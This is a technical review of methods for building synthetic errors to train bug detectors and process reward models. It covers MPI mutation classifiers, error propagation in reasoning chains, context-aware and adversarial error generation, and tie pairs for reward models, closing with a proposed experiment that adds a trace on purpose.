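In *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*, Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2026) made about 34,000 mutants from about 2,000 MPI programs in popular GitHub projects. MPI is a standard that lets many processes share a calculation by exchanging messages. Of the mutation rules, 33 insert an error, such as a barrier (a point where processes wait for each other) that only one process reaches. The researchers included two further rules that leave the program correct, for example by adding an extra broadcast (a message from one process to all the others), to stop a detector from succeeding just by recognising mutants.

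The researchers trained small classifiers to detect five types of error, and one more to detect errors of any type. They tested them on unseen programs from their own dataset and on MPI-BugBench, an independent set of about 2,000 short synthetic programs. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two classes.

| Error to detect | Own dataset | MPI-BugBench |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.863 | 0.530 |
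| Invalid parameter | 0.915 | 0.726 |
| Mismatched parameters | 0.865 | 0.407 |
| Calls in the wrong order | 0.909 | 0.471 |
| Missing call | 0.869 | 0.443 |
| Conflicting memory access | 0.878 | 0.521 |

Only the invalid-parameter classifier transferred well. On MPI-BugBench, the classifier for any error would tell a random faulty program from a random correct one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may be because the MPI-BugBench programs are much shorter than those from GitHub. The scores on the researchers' own dataset are somewhat inflated because copies of one program could appear in both the training and test data.

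Auville and colleagues then inserted their own errors into the MPI-BugBench programs. The mismatched-parameter classifier did best on errors inserted into correct programs and worst on the benchmark's original errors. It could therefore handle unfamiliar programs to some extent, but not errors from another source. This suggests that, despite the harmless mutants, it had learned to recognize the errors the rules produce or the traces they leave.

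Two harmless rules are probably too few to balance 33 harmful ones. They make an extra broadcast an unreliable sign of a faulty program, but a barrier that only one process reaches still appears only in faulty programs. A closer control would pair each harmful rule with a similar harmless one, such as a rule that inserts a barrier for every process. The researchers did not train a version without the harmless mutants, so it is unknown how much the mutants helped.

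The classifiers did find some natural errors. The researchers ran them on unlabelled GitHub programs and checked 50 high-confidence warnings by hand. In 29 cases the program contained an MPI error. The error was the predicted type in 19 of those, although eight of the 19 were copies of one program.

### Carrying an error forward

A rule that changes one step and leaves the rest alone makes the solution inconsistent. Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, drops 8 rolls and sells the others for £2 each.

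| Step | Correct solution | Error left alone | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 82 | 6 × 12 = 82 |
| 2 | 72 − 8 = 64 | 72 − 8 = 64 | 82 − 8 = 74 |
| 3 | 64 × 2 = 128 | 64 × 2 = 128 | 74 × 2 = 148 |

If the rule changes the result of 6 × 12 from 72 to 82 but leaves the later steps alone, the second step starts from 72, a number that appears nowhere earlier. A model could learn to spot that mismatch without multiplying anything. The final answer is also still correct. If the rule carries the error forward, the later steps fit the first one, so a model has to know what 6 × 12 is to find the error. Natural errors often look like this, since a model that has written 82 will usually go on to use it.

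When the chosen and rejected responses share a long ending, DPO can make the chosen response less likely. Carrying the error forward removes that shared ending, but DPO then also lowers the probability of "82 − 8 = 74", which is correct subtraction.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, used this method to train process reward models on logic problems:

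1. Build a correct chain of reasoning, and check each step with a symbolic prover, a program that determines whether a statement follows from others.
2. Insert an error that suits the rule used at one step. If the rule says that exactly one of two statements is true, the error may give both the same truth value.
3. Recompute all later steps as if the false conclusion were true.
4. Check that the false conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps, and discard the example if it does. Errors in the structure of the argument, such as circular reasoning, get a different check.
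5. Translate both chains into ordinary language, with the same names and background story.

They trained on 20,000 examples and counted every step from the error onwards as wrong. To test the reward model, they had it choose one of eight solutions that the original language model wrote for each problem, judging each solution by its weakest step. Using the reward model as the judge instead of the untrained model raised average accuracy over seven tests of logical reasoning from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

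The lead over other methods is smaller. The best judges trained on other data averaged 0.575 and 0.610. Chi and Wang report that their Llama model beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which they say averaged 0.574. But the seven scores they list for majority voting average 0.609, which would put it ahead of the Llama model. On one test, they list majority voting at 0.720, above the 0.604 given as the upper limit for any way of choosing among the eight answers, so one of the figures must be wrong.

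They also tested transfer to natural errors with ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in mathematical solutions written by language models. The Llama model's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The training data contained no mathematics, so this is some evidence of transfer, though the final score is low. A model that flags every solution, or none, scores close to zero on this test, so some of the gain may come from learning to flag some solutions and accept others.

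Chi and Wang did not train a model on the same errors with the later steps left unchanged, so their results don't isolate the effect of recomputing those steps. Some traces also remain. One type of error skips a necessary step, and in a published example the faulty chain has six steps while the correct one has seven. Another type repeats a step. These two types together make up about 10% of the data.

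### Edits that suit their context

Research on bug detectors offers better-controlled comparisons. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) trained the same small classifier on two sets of Java mutants, each made by a different rule. The first rule replaced an operator with any other operator, so a comparison could become a multiplication. The second allowed only operators of the same kind, such as `<` for `<=`. The table shows how often each classifier correctly judged whether code had a bug.

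| Replacement used in training | Mutants with any operator | Mutants with the same kind of operator | Real bugs and their fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator | 89.0% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Same kind of operator | 70.2% | 73.4% | 59.7% |

The classifier trained on arbitrary operators did very well on mutants made the same way but little better than chance on real code. An operator that makes no sense in its place is an obvious trace, and training with a second rule that removed this trace raised accuracy on real bugs by 5.8 points. That is about two standard errors if the 284 real examples each supplied a bug and a fix. The amount of training data was the same for both rules, so it doesn't explain the gain. But the second rule's errors are also harder to spot, so the gain could come from that, from removing the trace, or from both.

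Richter and Wehrheim then replaced the fixed rule with a language model. It hid one token, such as a variable name, and chose a substitute likely in that context. A larger model learned to detect these substitutions. The table shows its accuracy on artificial and real wrong-variable bugs, and on two other kinds of real bug.

| Training edits | Wrong variable, artificial | Wrong variable, real | Wrong operator, real | Wrong function call, real |
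|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 91.9% | 58.4% | 57.2% | 51.0% |
| Language model | 76.3% | 71.1% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Language model, then 2 million fixed-rule examples | 93.0% | 63.1% | 63.8% | 52.8% |

Training on the language model's edits raised accuracy on real wrong-variable bugs by 12.7 points, at least two standard errors. Further training on examples made by the fixed rule then raised accuracy on artificial bugs by 16.7 points and lowered it on the real wrong-variable bugs by 8.1. We would expect this pattern if fixed-rule examples teach a detector to recognise the rule. But the 8.1-point drop is less than two standard errors, and accuracy on the other real bugs did not fall.

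Using a language model affected more than the traces. The model was trained alongside the detector, so its edits were almost random at first and gradually became harder to detect. A substitute that the model rates as likely may also be correct, and the researchers did not check for this.

Software testers had tried context-dependent edits earlier, for a different purpose. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2016) replaced names with others of the right type from the same part of the program, and constants with values used elsewhere in the project. Adding the resulting mutants to the standard ones raised the share of real faults coupled to at least one mutant to 80%, in a set of 253 faults. The researchers preferred edits to which a language model assigned low probability, reasoning that unusual code tends to have more bugs. That may be sensible for finding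 gaps in a test suite, but in training data an unlikely edit is itself a clue to which response was corrupted.

### Letting a model choose the edit

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, kept a fixed set of edit rules but trained a second model to choose which one to apply and where. Their system, BugLab, aims for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{e\in R(s)} L_\theta\big(e(s)\big)\Big]$$

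Here $s$ is a program, $R(s)$ is the set of edits the rules allow, and $L_\theta(e(s))$ is the detector's loss in finding and repairing edit $e$. Trying every edit would take too long, so the second model, the selector, learns to predict which edits will give the detector the highest loss.

Selecting bugs that are hard to detect can remove traces that nobody has identified. Once the detector learns to use a trace, bugs with that trace become easy to detect, so the selector picks them less often. But a trace that every rule leaves will remain, because every bug available to the selector has it.

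The researchers tested two detector designs, a graph neural network and a transformer called GREAT, on artificial bugs and on 2,374 real ones from Python projects. The table shows how often each detector both found and repaired the bug.

| Training | Graph network, artificial | Graph network, real | GREAT, artificial | GREAT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 51.0% | 16.8% |
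| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% | 63.9% | 20.6% |
| Bugs chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 64.0% | 24.0% |
| Chosen bugs and harmless rewrites | 70.3% | 26.4% | 65.3% | 23.2% |

For the graph network, an ongoing supply of random bugs helped mainly with artificial bugs. The selector hardly changed scores on artificial bugs but raised scores on real bugs by 3.0 and 3.4 points, about 2.5 and 2.8 standard errors. Data size can't explain this gain, because the random and selected bugs used the same rules and the same number of training examples. The gain could come from difficulty, since the selector picks bugs for being hard.

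The harmless rewrites included renaming variables, deleting comments and turning `a < b` into `b > a`. The researchers applied them before inserting bugs, so both correct and faulty programs contained them. The rewrites improved the graph network by 2.2 points (1.7 standard errors) but did not improve GREAT. They don't resemble the bug-inserting edits, so they test the effect of more varied code more than the effect of hiding a trace.

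Choosing the hardest edits can also introduce wrong labels. For example, `x.find(y)` returns −1 when text `y` is missing from text `x`, and it never returns less, so changing `== -1` to `<= -1` has no effect on the program but is still labeled a bug. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt found that their detector had learned to report such harmless differences. The selector's bugs were also not especially realistic. Swapped arguments made up 24% of them but only 12% of the real bugs.

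### Letting a model write the error

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, replaced fixed rules with a generator model that rewrites a correct step from a mathematics solution. A process reward model then judges whether the rewritten step is correct. The generator gets 1 point for a wrong step that passes as correct, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gains a point for each right verdict and loses a point for each wrong one.

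A program supplies the true label by comparing the new step with the original. It requires the two to be similar in length and wording, then checks for differences in their algebra, numbers or units. In one example, the generator miscounted the odd numbers on a die early on. Later, it calculated two probabilities correctly but took a simple average where the problem required a weighted one.

The reward models then guided four language models on five mathematics tests. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best existing process reward model, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a test that differs from the training data. The gains calculated from their listed scores are smaller, at 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench. By those scores, the largest gain was 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, and the new method did 0.9 points worse on MATH500, the test closest to the training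 data. The changing errors may have kept the reward model from relying on a narrow set of clues, which would explain why it improved mainly on unfamiliar problems.

The reward model also helped train a model that writes solutions. Gemma-3-12B scored 80.0% on MATH500 and 48.2% on JEEBench after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Adding the adversarially trained reward model raised these scores to 86.8% and 58.6%, while adding the best existing reward model raised them to 83.0% and 51.6%.

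The cause of the gains is unclear. The correct examples were reference steps from the dataset and the wrong ones came from the generator, so the reward model could have used differences in style as a trace. Adversarial training should reduce these differences, because a step in a recognisable style would not fool the reward model. But it also makes the errors harder and more varied, and either effect could explain the gains. The ablation study changed the optimiser and the regularisation but not the errors, so it doesn't separate the two. The method also doesn't train the reward model on mistakes that the generator doesn't make. The reward model missed solutions that applied a theorem outside its conditions, and the researchers suspect that the generator seldom produced that mistake.

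### Pairs that should receive equal scores

Another way to make a model less likely to rely on a trace is to include pairs where the trace is present but neither answer should be preferred. *RRM* (2024) introduced a related method for reward models. It adds comparisons with answers taken from other questions, so that features unrelated to the question become poor predictors of the label.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds pairs that differ in quality. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one respect. It makes these edits on request rather than by applying a rule. Crome then reuses pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal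 Decomposition* (2026), RRM focuses on weakening the influence of irrelevant features, while Crome focuses on strengthening that of relevant ones.

The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible orders, as in cross-pairing. A short calculation, worked out here, shows how ties discourage the use of a trace. Suppose each pair appears once with its own question and once as a tie, and a scorer relies only on a trace that adds $t$ to the gap whatever the question. Its total loss is

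$$\log(1+e^{-t})+\tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^{-t})+\log(1+e^{t})\big]$$

This starts at 1.39 when $t=0$ and reaches its minimum of 1.12 at $t=\log 3$. A scorer that uses the question can approach 0.69 by separating the answers in the first case and scoring them equally in the second.

Ties could do harm if the error can be detected without the question. In the Natalia problem, "32/4 = 19" is false whatever the question, but a tie would train the model to treat it as no worse than "48/2 = 24". The method suits errors that can't be detected without the question, such as a wrong operator with the result carried forward.

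Srivastava and colleagues trained three models with each method on the same preference data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's largest and most consistent advantage over RRM was on safety questions. On the hardest chat questions, it did worse than RRM with two of the three models.

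The ablations are more directly relevant to traces. Every version of Crome trained with ties did better than one trained without them. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Another version rewrote the worse answer until its content matched the better one's, then labelled the two as equal. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings stay the same after changes such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

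These ablations come close to removing only the traces, because they keep the quality-changing edits and add pairs that make other features less useful. But the versions with ties also had more training pairs. The researchers kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong, so the comparisons with RRM and ordinary training mix the effect of ties with that of harder examples.

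### Adding a trace on purpose

None of these experiments changes only the trace. Removing a trace usually means changing the edit, which also changes the error. Adding a known trace to a fairly clean set of pairs would be an easier way to change the trace alone.

With code, for example, a researcher could take one set of correct programs and mutants, all with comments, and make three versions of the data:

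- **No trace.** All programs keep their comments.
- **One-sided trace.** A script removes the comments from every mutant but from none of the correct programs.
- **Balanced trace.** A script removes the comments from each program with a probability of one half, whether it is correct or not.

The bugs, the problems and the number of pairs are the same in all three versions. The researcher would train a model on each version with DPO, then count the natural errors in each model's solutions to new problems. If the model trained with the one-sided trace makes more errors than the other two, the trace must have interfered with learning about the bugs. The researcher can use the balanced version to check that the missing comments themselves don't cause the difference.

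The size of the effect should depend on how often the trace appears, since mutants that keep their comments still push the model to learn about the bugs. Removing the comments from different shares of the mutants would show how common a trace has to be before it does harm, and therefore how thoroughly dataset builders need to clean their data.
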